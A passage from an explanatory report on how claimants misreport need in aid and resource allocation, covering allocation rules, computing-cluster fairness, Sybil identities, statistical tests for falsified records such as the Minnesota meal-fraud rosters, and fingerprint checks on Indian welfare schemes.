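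The uniform rule gives less to the places in greatest need than a proportional rule would with honest reports. Suppose the three districts need 10,000, 40,000 and 70,000 rations, and 60,000 are again available. If the reports are honest, a proportional rule gives the districts 5,000, 20,000 and 35,000, enough for half of each district's need. The uniform rule gives them 10,000, 25,000 and 25,000, so the district in greatest need gets only 36 percent of what it needs. Cachon and Lariviere's *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) reports a similar trade-off among shops. No rule that makes the shops order honestly also maximises their total profit, and switching to an honest rule can leave the supplier and even the shops worse off.

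People also misreport when honesty would serve them best. Gürbüz, a supply-chain researcher, describes laboratory experiments in which participants played shop managers ordering from a central warehouse. They ordered their true demand 45 percent of the time under the uniform rule, but less than 10 percent of the time under the proportional rule and under a linear rule that cuts every order by the same amount. Exaggeration grew as participants learned that others were doing it, and it reduced both their own profits and total profits. An allocator should therefore expect a good rule to reduce exaggeration but not end it.

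The uniform rule also relies on claimants having no use for more than they need. If the district that needs 10,000 rations can sell any surplus, it gains by claiming at least 20,000, because each of the three districts then gets 20,000. When every claimant wants as much as possible, the uniform rule becomes an equal split regardless of need.

*Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) examines a case in which claimants wanted the extra they requested. It covers 73 large stores in a Chinese supermarket chain, all supplied by one warehouse in Shanghai. The warehouse filled orders in the sequence they arrived, so a store that ordered more than it wanted would only have received unwanted goods. However, the stores could see the warehouse's stock. When the stock of a product fell to its lowest tenth, the warehouse filled only 36 percent of orders, compared with 95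 percent at other times, and stores became 31 percent more likely to order. They were stocking up before supplies ran out. Aid agencies should expect the same when people hear of a funding cut, and a sudden rise in requests may reflect fear of the cut more than fraud.

Claimants may also gain from a rival's shortage. Cho and Tang (2014), in *Capacity Allocation Under Retail Competition*, cite a proof that the uniform rule fails to prevent inflated orders when two shops compete for the same customers. Two warring authorities might likewise inflate their requests if each benefits from hunger in the other's territory.

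### Sharing a computing cluster

Operators of shared computing clusters must divide several resources at once, mainly processors (CPUs) and memory, among users who state what each of their tasks needs. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposed a rule for this that removes the incentive to lie under certain assumptions.

In a talk on their proposal, Ghodsi and colleagues described users of real clusters who were already gaming the rules. One cloud provider set separate quotas for two kinds of work, map and reduce. Some users found that the map quota was low and ran map work in the reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 percent of the time, so users ran programs that did nothing but loop. An operator can measure what users consume instead of asking them what they need, but the looping programs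 show that users can inflate consumption too.

Under dominant resource fairness, a user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest share of, and the rule makes these largest shares equal across users. Suppose a cluster has 9 CPUs and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each task of user A needs 1 CPU and 4 gigabytes, and each task of user B needs 3 CPUs and 1 gigabyte. The rule lets A run three tasks and B run two, which uses all the CPUs. A then holds 12 of the 18 gigabytes and B holds 6 of the 9 CPUs, so each has two thirds of their dominant resource.

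If A claims that each task needs 6 gigabytes, the rule gives A 13.5 gigabytes but only 2.25 CPUs. Even if the cluster can run fractions of tasks, A completes 2.25 tasks instead of 3. *No justified complaints* (2011), which proposes a rival rule based on bottlenecks, explains why such lies fail: a false claim brings the user either capacity they cannot use or less of what they need. But A did get an extra 1.5 gigabytes, and if A could sell that memory for more than the lost computing was worth, A would profit from the lie, just as a camp manager profits from surplus food.

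Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody can do better by misreporting what they need. Dominant resource fairness has this property when users need resources in fixed proportions and the operator can divide tasks into fractions. Real tasks usually can't be divided, and *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (Metin, 2025) shows that a user can then gain by lying. Suppose two users share a cluster with room for four identical tasks. If both are honest, each runs two. If one claims that each of its tasks is three times its real size, the scheduler grants one task to each user, and the liar runs three real tasks in the oversized slot while the honest user runs one.

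The liar can gain much more in a bigger cluster. If the cluster has room for 100 tasks and one user claims that a single task needs the space of 90, the scheduler will grant it, because it always serves whoever has the smallest share so far. The liar then runs 90 tasks and the honest user 10, instead of 50 each. Limiting the size of claims would help, but as Metin notes, it would also shut out users whose tasks really are large.

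Strategy-proof rules can also waste a lot of capacity. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (Lou and Luo, 2026) compares them with the allocation that has the highest total benefit among those where nobody envies anyone else and everyone does at least as well as under an equal split. With two resources and 100 users, the paper's new rule loses at most about 1 percent of that total. With three resources, no strategy-proof rule that protects everyone's equal share, even a randomized one, can guarantee more than a third of the total, and with four, no more than a quarter. These are worst cases, and an ordinary cluster may lose much less.

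### One claimant with several names

Strategy-proofness protects against users who lie about what their tasks need, but the proofs assume a fixed list of users. If A opens a second account in the cluster with 9 CPUs, the rule equalises three shares instead of two. A's accounts together complete about 4.2 tasks instead of 3, and B completes about 1.4 instead of 2, although every stated need is true.

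The uniform rule has the same weakness. If one of the three districts that need 40,000 rations splits itself into two districts on paper, there are four claimants and each gets 15,000, so the divided district collects 30,000. This is the same allocation as when one district doubles its claim under the proportional rule. Under the proportional rule, a district gains nothing by splitting an honest claim for 40,000 into two claims for 20,000. An allocator that switches from the proportional rule to the uniform rule to stop exaggeration therefore gives districts a reason to invent claimants.

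Computer scientists call the use of several invented identities a Sybil attack. In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) point out that the usual theory of allocation rules implicitly treats the cost of a new identity as infinite, while most research on false names treats it as zero. They study the costs in between.

In one example, an allocator splits a reward of 10 equally among all registered identities, and each identity costs 0.1 to create. If three other identities are already registered, a new participant nets 2.4 by registering once and 3.8 by registering twice. By the same formula, the best choice is 14 identities, which net 6.8. If there are four participants and each chooses the best number given the others' choices, each creates 18 or 19 identities and nets about 0.6. Together they spend about three quarters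 of the reward on creating identities.

An allocator can remove the incentive to create false identities even when they are free, but it then hands out very little of the supply when there are many claimants. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna proved that the best such rule halves everyone's share each time another identity registers. One claimant gets the whole supply, two get half each and three get a quarter each. Registering a second identity gains a claimant nothing, because the two halved shares add up to the original one. With ten honest claimants, each gets 1/512 of the supply, and more than 98 percent goes undistributed.

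The allocator can distribute far more if false names are expensive. When thousands of people share a supply equally, an extra name brings its owner about one extra ration, so a false name is not worth creating if it costs at least as much as the ration is worth. The risk of detection can impose that cost. If the chance of detection *p* is 20 percent, the ration's value *v* is $100 and the penalty *F* is $400, the expected loss from a false name, *p*(*v* + *F*), is $100. The condition that deters false registration therefore also protects an equal split against invented claimants. No sharing formula can impose this cost by itself, so the allocator also needs identity checks, inspections or penalties.

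### The threat model

People who can misreport need differ greatly in what they risk by doing so. An allocator therefore needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack the system, what they can access, what they stand to gain and what they risk. The same penalty on paper can also deter some of these people much more than others. A family that loses its ration for a year may go hungry, while an official who inflates a district total may at worst lose a posting. The official's lie can also bring in thousands of times as much food, and stricter household interviews would do little to prevent it.

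Most defences check for inflated claims, so they miss authorities and village leaders who hide need. An allocator that investigates only the districts with the largest increases in reported need would probably never look at a besieged town that reports nothing.

Some people who make false claims have no role in the programme. A fraud ring may apply online from another country with stolen or invented identities. It cannot alter a village list or bribe a camp manager as easily as a local official could, but it can file thousands of applications at once, and each additional one takes little extra effort or money.

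| Who | Signals they can reach | Gain | Cost and risk | Direction of the lie | Defence most likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Its own answers, movable possessions, reported household size | One benefit, or a larger one | Effort, and possibly the loss of aid it depends on | Usually overstates need | Questions about things that are hard to hide, with occasional visits |
| Enumerator | Every interview they record | Bribes, or pay for interviews that never took place | Loss of a job | Usually up, but invented answers can err either way | Repeat interviews by someone else, chosen at random |
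| Camp manager | Headcounts, lists, which families visitors meet | A share of real rations and most of a ghost's | Low where agencies depend on the manager for access | Adds ghosts and relatives, and leaves out people from other groups | Registration and payment that bypass the manager |
| Official | District totals, registers, scoring data, survey permits | Surplus supplies, bribes, votes, or less blame for a famine | Often low, because prosecutions are rare | Up if the official controls the aid, down if need is embarrassing | Data the official does not control, and funding that depends on access to the register |
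| Armed group | Roads, permits, and what residents dare to say | Food, taxes on aid, military advantage | Usually little, unless donors cut off aid | Up if it would control the food, down if its enemy would | Satellite images and interviews with people who have left |
| Outside fraud ring | Online applications, with stolen or invented identities | Many benefits at once | A small cost per identity and a low risk of arrest | Up | Identity checks that make each extra name expensive |
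| Allocator's own staff | Any record, cutoff, payment or inspection report | Bribes, stolen supplies, or a quiet career | Dismissal or prosecution | Up to steal, down to hide a failure | Separate duties, records that staff cannot edit, and outside audits |

The people in the table often collude, as refugees and registration workers did in Uganda, so a defence that relies on one of them to report another can fail. A camp manager who shares the proceeds with an inspector has little to fear from the inspection. Checks are most useful when the person doing them gains nothing from the lie and does not need the camp manager's or official's permission to do the work.

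## What traces does manipulation leave in the data?

People who falsify need information usually have to invent or alter many entries quickly, and their shortcuts leave patterns, such as a cluster of scores just below a cutoff or the same list of names at several sites. An allocator can look for these patterns in records it already holds, without asking a camp manager or an official for access. Simple tests can find most of these patterns, but a careful manipulator who knows the test can usually avoid leaving them.

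### Scores piled up at a cutoff

The break at 47 in Colombia's poverty scores was large enough to see on a graph. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, developed a formal test for breaks of this kind. The analyst sorts the scores into narrow bins, none of which straddles the cutoff, and fits a smooth line to the heights of the bins, separately on each side. Bins near the cutoff count most. The two lines give the density of people just above the cutoff, *f*<sub>+</sub>, and just below it, *f*<sub>−</sub>. The size of the break is

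θ = ln *f*<sub>+</sub> − ln *f*<sub>−</sub>.

If the lines meet, θ is zero. If there are 600 people per point of score just above the cutoff and 900 just below it, θ is ln(600/900), or about −0.41. The analyst then tests whether chance could plausibly produce a value that far from zero.

McCrary tried the test on US votes. He found no break at 50 percent in the Democratic share of the vote in elections to the House of Representatives, where nobody can control the result precisely, but he found strong evidence of a break in votes inside the House, where members can make deals and see whether their colleagues keep them. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma later designed a version of the test that needs no bins and has one setting for the analyst to choose instead of two.

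The test works only if people push scores mostly in one direction. McCrary imagines teachers lowering the marks of some pupils who would benefit from summer school and raising the marks of an equal number who would not. The changes cancel out, so the density stays smooth. A mayor could do the same by moving 500 supporters below a poverty cutoff and 500 opponents above it. That would be worse for poor families than only adding supporters, because it would take benefits away from people who qualify.

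A manipulator can also move people well past the cutoff. The Colombian municipality that gave about 45,000 people a score of 31 put them 16 points below the cutoff, too far away to add to the pile at 47. A break in the scores at the cutoff doesn't prove that anyone lied, because honest appeals against wrong scores could also produce one, as may have happened in Georgia.

Passing the test is weak evidence against manipulation, especially in a small programme. Suppose only 40 households in a district score within a point of the cutoff, and 26 of them qualify while 14 do not. Chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time, so most analysts would not call it a break. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests on data from 36 published studies that relied on cutoffs. In more than 44 percent of the tests, the data could not rule out a 50 percent jump in density at the cutoff.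 An allocator should therefore find out how large a break the test could have missed before taking reassurance from a smooth graph.

### Copied answers

An enumerator who invents interviews often copies earlier ones. An analyst looks for copies by comparing each pair of interviews and recording the share of identical answers.

Suppose a survey has 100 yes-or-no questions. In a mixed town where half of households say yes to each question and the answers are unrelated, two honest households will agree on about 50 answers and almost never on 85, so a pair that agrees on 85 very probably includes a copy. But in a poor camp, nine households in ten may give the same answer to each question because hardly anyone owns a bed, a radio or a bicycle. Two honest households there will agree on 82 answers on average, and about a quarter of honest pairs will agree on at least 85. A threshold that works in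 the town would wrongly flag much of the camp.

Comparing enumerators who worked in the same place is safer. If one enumerator's households resemble each other far more than a colleague's households on the next street, poverty is unlikely to explain the similarity.

A falsifier who copies interviews can escape a check for near-duplicates by randomly changing one answer in five in each copy, so that two copies agree on only about 68 answers in 100. These changes tend to create impossible households, such as one with four children at school and no children at home, so an allocator should also check whether the answers fit together. Real interviews reused from a distant district can pass both checks, and the allocator will notice them only if it compares interviews across districts and with earlier years.

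### Invented children in Minnesota

Court evidence from Minnesota shows in detail what fabricated beneficiary lists look like. The US federal child nutrition programme pays for each meal a site serves to a child in need. The money passes through the state's education department to a sponsor, which is supposed to monitor the sites and keeps 10 to 15 percent as a fee. A sponsor therefore earns more when its sites report more children. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government relaxed the rules to let restaurants take part and sites hand out food away from schools.

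One sponsor, a non-profit called Feeding Our Future, handled about $3.4 million of this money in 2019 and nearly $200 million in 2021. It opened more than 250 sites, some of which claimed to feed thousands of children a day within days or weeks of being set up. According to the IRS's *U.S. Attorney announces federal charges against 47 defendants* (2022), the sites supported their claims with false invoices, meal counts and attendance rosters. One roster used names from a website called listofrandomnames.com.

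Joshua Parks, an investigator for the US tax agency, compared the rosters with school records and with each other. The table's findings come from his testimony at two trials, as reported by Sahan Journal (2024) and in KSTP's *IRS agent testifies about fake, ‘frankly absurd’ names on attendance rosters*, except in the last row, which comes from FOX 9's *Feeding Our Future*.

| Check | What the rosters and claims showed | How a careful forger could pass |
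|---|---|---|
| Names against school enrolment | 177 of more than 3,000 names matched any of 193,000 pupils | Copy names from a school list |
| One week against the next | The same 1,082 names in the same order throughout January and February 2021 | Shuffle the list and drop some names each week |
| One site against another | Nearly three quarters of the names at a Bloomington site also appeared at a site ten miles away | Write a separate list for each site |
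| Ages | A child aged 8 on one page was 16 on the next | Keep one age for each name |
| Odd names | "Friday Donations", "Serious Problem", "Flavor Doe" | Read the list before sending it |
| Claims against population | 3,000 children a day, seven days a week, in a town of about 21,000 people | Claim fewer children |

The repeated list is the strongest evidence in the table. Even if each child missed only one week in a thousand, the chance of all 1,082 attending every week for eight weeks would be about 1 in 6,000. The list also keeps the same order every week, which would not happen if real children were queuing.

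The mismatch with school records is harder to interpret. Defence lawyers had argued that most of the sites were open to anyone, that children could visit several in a day and that the sites did not have to check identity. Children below school age or at private schools would also be missing from the districts' records. These points could explain some missing names and some overlap between sites, but hardly a match rate below 6 percent. No defence lawyer cross-examined Parks on the day of this testimony.

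Feeding Our Future's funding grew almost sixtyfold in two years, which looked odd even without the rosters. State officials questioned the number of sites and claims. The sponsor's founder, Aimee Bock, assured them that it was monitoring the sites, accused them of discrimination, and sued when they rejected new sites.

The prosecutions are continuing. In June 2024, at the trial where Parks first testified, a jury convicted five of the seven defendants and acquitted the other two (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Jury finds five of seven defendants guilty in Feeding Our Future trial*, 2024). In May 2026 a judge sentenced Bock to 500 months in prison for leading a scheme that fraudulently obtained more than $240 million (IRS, *Feeding Our Future ringleader sentenced to 500 months*, 2026). Prosecutors had charged 79 people by March 2026 (FOX 9, *Minnesota fraud*) and had won 68 convictions by July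 (Department of Justice, 2026). A jury convicted another defendant on all counts on 21 October (Blume, *Guilty verdict*, 2026).

### Ages and digits

Some of the rosters used a spreadsheet formula that picked a random age from 7 to 17. A single page made this way looks plausible, but the formula can pick a new age each time someone reuses the list. If it does, each name has a one in eleven chance of keeping the same age, so about 909 of 1,000 names would change age from one month to the next. On an honest roster, about 83 of 1,000 children would have a birthday that month, and each would be one year older.

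Analysts also look at the final digits of large counts. If a site counts its meals and serves several hundred or more a day, about a tenth of its daily totals should end in each digit. If 60 of 200 totals end in 0, when chance would give about 20, somebody is almost certainly rounding or inventing them. The test can't distinguish rounding from invention. Round numbers are therefore good evidence that nobody counted but much weaker evidence of theft, since a busy volunteer who writes "about 300" may be honest.

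Another digit test uses Benford's law, which predicts that in many collections of numbers about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. It applies to figures that range from tens to tens of thousands, such as village populations. It is useless for a food site whose daily count always lies between 2,000 and 3,000, because nearly all the true totals begin with 2.

Where few people have birth certificates, many honest adults give ages that end in 0 or 5. A refugee register in which every last digit is equally common may therefore have been generated by a computer. An analyst should compare the register with a trustworthy one of similar people rather than with an even distribution of digits. A forger who can get the trustworthy register can also imitate its irregularities.

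### Official counts and household surveys

An independent survey can expose exaggeration in an official total even when every individual record looks correct. The analyst asks a random sample of households about what the official figure measures, such as whether a child is vaccinated, and compares the two rates.

Childhood vaccination became an important test case because donors paid according to the number of children reported as vaccinated. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries, offered governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) estimated coverage from surveys in 193 countries and compared it with official reports. In the 51 countries that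 received the payments up to 2006, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children. The survey-based estimate was 7.4 million, with a plausible range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. At $20 a child, the survey-based estimate justified about $150 million in payments, but Gavi had paid $290 million.

Official figures were already above survey estimates before the payments began. Lim and colleagues found that after Gavi's launch in 1999, official coverage worldwide rose from 81 to 90 percent, while survey estimates rose from 69 to 74 percent. They also found that the gap grew significantly when a country received payments, after allowing for differences between countries and years. This is better evidence that the payments mattered. Gavi replied that the study had found no misuse of funds, and the World Health Organization and UNICEF stood by their own coverage estimates.

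Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, compared official vaccination figures with 71 national surveys for children in the years 2009 to 2013. Official coverage exceeded survey coverage by a median of 27 percentage points for DTP3, the vaccine whose reported coverage had earned money from Gavi, and by 26 to 30 points for four others. This weakens the case that the payments caused the inflation, because if officials had inflated only the figure that earned money, the gap should be larger for DTP3.

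Honest mistakes about population could produce equal gaps for all vaccines. If a district has 10,000 infants but the ministry thinks it has 8,000, then 7,200 vaccinations of any type appear as 90 percent coverage instead of 72 percent. However, a clinic that invented records for nonexistent children would also inflate the figures for several vaccines at once. Dolan and MacNeil's data come from later years than Lim and colleagues' and count only vaccinations confirmed by a card, so lost cards probably account for part of the gap. The payments probably made official figures less accurate, but a sizeable gap would have existed without them.

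Payment per head seems to have had a larger effect on reported school enrolment. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, compared official figures with household surveys across Africa. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* summarises the results from 46 surveys in 21 countries. While parents paid school fees, official enrolment exceeded survey enrolment by only 2.4 percentage points. After governments abolished fees, and some instead paid schools a grant for each pupil, the gap grew by roughly 10 points. According to the Center, official enrolment in Kenya rose after the government abolished fees, while enrolment in surveys stayed flat.

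Constant errors in population figures can't explain the result, because the comparison tracks how the gap changed. A rush of new pupils might have made school records less accurate, but careless records should sometimes understate enrolment too. Sandefur and Glassman conclude that schools misled their own governments about enrolment, and that governments misled foreign donors about vaccination. They estimate that Gavi's payments led 41 African countries to overstate vaccination coverage by 5 percent, far less than the full gap between official and survey figures.

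A survey reveals only fairly large exaggerations. Suppose a district has 200,000 people, of whom 50,000 are hungry, and a survey of 400 randomly chosen people finds the correct rate of 25 percent. The margin of error is just over four percentage points either way, or about 8,500 people. The survey would therefore not expose an official who claimed 55,000, or show which 5,000 names were false. The official can also make the survey agree with a false figure by choosing which villages the interviewers visit or by telling families what to say.

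### Counting shelters from above

An allocator can use satellite images to get a shelter count that no camp manager can edit. An analyst, or a model trained to recognise roofs, counts the shelters and multiplies the total by the average number of people in each, which someone has to measure on the ground. A camp with 12,000 shelters and an average of 4.5 people in each holds about 54,000 people.

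Most of the uncertainty lies in the average number of people per shelter. If it could be anywhere from 4 to 6, the camp might hold between 48,000 and 72,000 people. A register of 80,000 would then be very suspicious, but one of 65,000 would be within the range despite being 20 percent above the best estimate. The method therefore catches large inflation, or a camp that exists only on paper. It is also useful where an authority hides need, because new shelters outside a besieged town are visible even if no surveyor can get there.

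Overhead images reveal little about refugees who rent rooms in a city, and trees or cloud can hide a settlement. A camp manager can also put up empty shelters. If a frame of sticks and plastic sheeting costs $30 and supports a claim for $100 a month, the first transfer more than covers its cost. The fake camps that researchers have reported in southern Somalia might look real from above. Repeated images make this deception harder, because an occupied camp changes as people wear paths between shelters and patch their roofs, but only a visit at an unexpected hour would settle whether anyone sleeps there.

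### How often is a flag correct?

When an allocator runs such tests on a whole register, many of the records it flags may be true. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of the false records and wrongly flags 2 percent of the true ones. Among a million records, if 5 percent are false, it flags 40,000 of the 50,000 false records and 19,000 of the 950,000 true ones, so about 68 percent of its flags are correct. If only 1 percent are false, it flags 8,000 false records and 19,800 true ones, and about 29 percent of its flags are correct.

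In general, if a share π of the records is false, the detector catches a share *s* of them and it wrongly flags a share *w* of the true ones, the share of flags that are correct is

π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*w*).

| False records in the register | False records flagged | True records flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 200,000 | 15,000 | 93% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 19,000 | 68% |
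| 1% | 8,000 | 19,800 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 800 | 19,980 | 4% |

The same detector could work well in a settlement where officials have invented a quarter of the residents and very badly in a well-run town. For 68 percent of the records it flags to be false when only 1 percent of all records are, it would have to flag fewer than 0.4 percent of the true ones, a fifth of the share it flags now.

Running a second test on the flagged records helps a great deal if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the second test has the same error rates, and the allocator applies it to the 27,800 records flagged when 1 percent are false. It flags 6,400 false records again but only 396 true ones, so 94 percent of the remaining flags are correct. However, the allocator now misses 36 percent of the false records instead of 20 percent. Real tests also often share mistakes. A refugee family without birth certificates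 may have rounded ages, inconsistent spellings and a household that resembles its neighbours', and each test will flag it for the same reason.

South Africa's government is working through 4,323 high-risk cases flagged by its check for "ghost workers" on the public payroll, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *Probe flags over 4K 'ghosts' drawing state salaries*. The Treasury opened an online platform from June to August 2026 for officials whose details did not match the population register, and will publish its findings in the 2027 budget. Until then, it is unclear how many of the 4,323 are ghosts and how many are real employees whose records contain errors such as a misspelled name. An allocator that stopped payment based on the flags alone could harm thousands of honest people.

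### Training a detector on past fraud

A machine-learning detector learns from records already labelled true or false, and these labels are scarce because each one requires an investigation. In Minnesota, sites submitted false claims in 2020 and 2021, and juries were still reaching verdicts in those cases in October 2026. A model trained only on convictions would therefore learn from methods that were already five years old.

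The labels also reflect where investigators looked. Suppose two districts each have 20,000 records, of which 1,000 are false. Inspectors have checked a fifth of the records in the first district, which is near the capital, and a fiftieth in the second, where roads are bad. They find about 200 false records in the first and 20 in the second. If the training data treat every unchecked record as true, a model will rate the first district ten times as risky, although both have the same rate of false records. If the allocator then uses these ratings to decide where to send inspectors, they will find still more fraud in the first district, and the next version of the model will exaggerate the difference further.

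Labels also come disproportionately from careless fraud. A model trained on the Minnesota rosters would learn to detect repeated lists and children whose recorded ages jump eight years overnight. It would learn nothing about a forger who copied a real school list, because that forger is probably still unlabelled or labelled honest. Undetected fraud also distorts the error rates that developers measure, because flagging a false record that no inspector has found counts as a mistake and missing it counts as a success.

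Overall accuracy is an especially misleading measure because, when 1 percent of records are false, a program that never flags anything is 99 percent accurate. A useful evaluation gives the share of false records caught and the share of true records wrongly flagged, both measured on a random sample that inspectors have checked regardless of what the model predicted. The same sample provides the base rate, the share of all records that are false, which is needed to calculate how many flags are correct. It can also supply training labels that do not depend on which records were already under suspicion. But if 1 percent of records are false, 2,000 random checks will find only about 20 false ones, too few to train most models and barely enough to estimate how many the detector misses.

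## What can identity checks catch, and what do they miss?

A careful forger can give invented people plausible names, ages and answers, but not fingerprints. Aid agencies and governments therefore scan recipients' fingerprints, eyes or faces in person. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, a check of this kind reduced theft from wages and pensions without shutting out eligible people. In Jharkhand, another Indian state, between 1.5 and 2 million eligible people lost their benefits at some point, partly because of stricter checks on food rations.

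### How a machine recognises a person

At enrolment, an operator scans a person's fingers or irises, or photographs their face, and software turns each image into a template, a compact numerical description. A fingerprint template usually lists the points where ridges end or split. An iris template encodes the texture of the coloured ring around the pupil. For faces, a neural network produces a list of numbers that should be similar across photographs of the same person.

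Two scans of the same finger never produce identical templates, because people press at different angles and their skin may be wet or dirty. The software therefore calculates how similar two templates are and declares a match above a set threshold. A false match occurs when it matches two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two scans from the same person. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

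One-to-one verification compares a scan with the single record a person claims as their own, such as when a widow presents her card to collect a pension. One-to-many deduplication compares a new applicant with everyone already on the register. The same type of error harms different people in these two checks.

| | False match | False non-match |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | An impostor collects someone else's aid | An eligible person goes home with nothing |
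| Deduplication | An honest applicant looks like a cheat | A duplicate stays on the list |

### A million people make 500 billion pairs

A register of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a register of a million people contains about 500 billion. If the software wrongly matches one pair in a billion, a search of the whole register produces about 500 wrong matches. At a rate of one in a million, it produces about 500,000.

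A false match rate of one in a million is excellent for verification, since a thief with a stolen card would almost never pass. In deduplication, the software compares the last of a million people to join with the 999,999 others, and at that rate it has a 63 percent chance of wrongly matching that person with at least one of them.

When a system compares everyone on a register with everyone else, the number of wrong matches grows roughly with the square of the number of people. By early 2018 the UN refugee agency's biometric system had helped to register about 4.4 million refugees in 48 countries (UNHCR, 2018). Comparing them all with one another would involve 9.7 trillion pairs and, at one error per billion comparisons, produce about 9,700 wrong matches. Aadhaar, India's national identity system, had issued more than 850 million numbers by June 2015. At the same error rate, a full comparison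 would produce about 360 million wrong matches, so a system of that size needs a far lower error rate.

Requiring several fingers to match reduces false matches, but by less when the fingers' errors are related. Suppose one finger gives a false match for one pair of people in a million. If a second finger had the same error rate and its errors were unrelated, requiring both to match would cut the rate to one in a trillion. Comparing a million people with one another would then produce fewer than one false match on average. But a farm worker's ridges are often worn on both hands, and the same dusty scanner reads every finger. If the second finger also falsely matches for one in every thousand pairs that the first falsely matched, the combined rate is one in a billion, which gives about 500 false matches.

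Requiring both fingers to match also lets more duplicates through. If the software fails to recognise each finger 2 percent of the time, it misses about 4 percent of duplicates when both must match. Systems that record all ten fingers can add up the match scores instead, so that strong agreement on eight outweighs two unreadable ones. Recording both irises is especially useful, because a person's left and right irises differ about as much as two strangers' do. Faces are weaker evidence in a large search, since relatives look alike and children's faces change quickly.

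Staff then have to review the remaining matches, comparing photographs, ages and home villages. At five minutes each, 500 matches take one person about a week, while 500,000 would take more than 20 years. Suppose the register also contains 10,000 real duplicates and the software finds 98 percent of them. With 500 wrong matches, 95 percent of the flags are correct, but with 500,000, fewer than 2 percent are. Reviewers who nearly always see innocent people may stop checking carefully.

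In verification, the false non-match rate matters more. If a million people collect a ration every month and the scanner fails to recognise 2 percent of them, 20,000 people get nothing that month. If the failures were random, about 22 percent of recipients would lose at least one ration in a year. If worn fingerprints cause the failures, the same 20,000 people might get nothing all year. An allocator can prevent this by giving people their rations another way when a scan fails, but an official can abuse that exception to issue rations to a ghost recipient.

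### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

India's rural employment scheme guaranteed each rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. Local officials called field assistants recorded who had worked, and the state released wages based on those records. A field assistant could report that a worker owed 100 rupees had earned 150, pay the worker 90, and keep 60. Some reported work by people who did not exist, and others used the names of real villagers who had received neither work nor pay. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, call these villagers quasi-ghosts.

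The state introduced smartcards to pay these wages and the pensions of old people, widows and disabled people. Staff usually stored all ten of a recipient's fingerprints and a photograph on a chip in the card. To collect money, a recipient put the card into a handheld device and scanned a randomly selected finger. The device compared the print with the record on the card and printed a receipt. Banks and their contractors hired local women to make the payments. State rules barred relatives of village officials from the job, but some officials still tried to influence the hiring.

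Muralidharan and colleagues persuaded the government to decide by lottery which places would get the system first. In eight districts with about 19 million rural people, 112 subdistricts started early and 45 comparison subdistricts started more than two years later. The researchers compared official payment records with the amounts that about 8,100 households said they had received. By that time, only about half of payments in the early subdistricts went to people with cards, so the results reflect a partly implemented system.

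The government spent the same in both groups, but households in the smartcard areas reported earning 24 percent more from the scheme. The researchers estimate that 30.7 percent of the wage money went missing in the comparison areas and 18 percent in the smartcard areas. The estimated difference is imprecise (*p* = 0.11), partly because households with job cards had an average of 1.9, so the researchers had to scale up the official payments. A simpler comparison per job card also found a drop in missing money, with somewhat stronger statistical support. Pension losses fell from about 6 to about 3 percent.

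Most of the improvement in wages came from reducing quasi-ghosts, which are real households that report receiving none of the wages officially paid to them. In the comparison areas, these households held 26 percent of the job cards with official payments, and the smartcards cut this share by about 8 percentage points. Officials could no longer collect these people's wages without their fingerprints, and seem to have responded by giving them real work. The share of households working on the scheme rose from 42 to 49 percent. Ghost households made up 11 percent of the sample, and the smartcards did not measurably reduce their number, because the state kept paying people who had no card.

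That exception also protected honest workers, because anyone without a card could still collect cash against a paper list. The researchers found no group that the new system had made worse off, and wages arrived six to ten days sooner. Among workers who had used or enrolled for a card, 60 percent feared that the reader would fail, but 90 percent preferred the new system. Reduced wage theft saved an estimated $38.5 million a year, more than nine times the cost of the system.

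### Food rations in Jharkhand

Jharkhand applied the identity check more strictly. The state distributes subsidised grain through local ration shops, and it began to require buyers to give a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop checked against Aadhaar. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar again had the government introduce the change by lottery, this time across 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries.

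A 2020 version of the study found that the fingerprint requirement by itself did not reduce leakage. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not previously linked an identity number to their ration card received 10 percent less.

The state then began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. If a shop received ten tonnes and its machine recorded sales of eight, the state assumed that two tonnes were left and sent eight the next month. A dealer who had already sold those two tonnes illegally would then be short of grain, and could pass the shortage on to customers. Leakage fell sharply after this reform, but households also received less grain. The published version, *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), concludes that the reforms together reduced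 corruption but substantially harmed legitimate beneficiaries, 1.5 to 2 million of whom lost access to benefits at some point.

In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues objected that the researchers' public summaries gave the impression that the study provided experimental evidence that fingerprint checks had reduced leakage, when it "does nothing of the sort". They are right about the fingerprint requirement, which was the part the researchers tested by lottery. The evidence of reduced theft comes from the later reform, which the state did not assign by lottery, so other changes at the time could explain some of the drop. It is still reasonable evidence that dealers stole less when the state stopped replacing grain they could not account for.

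### Why the two states got different results

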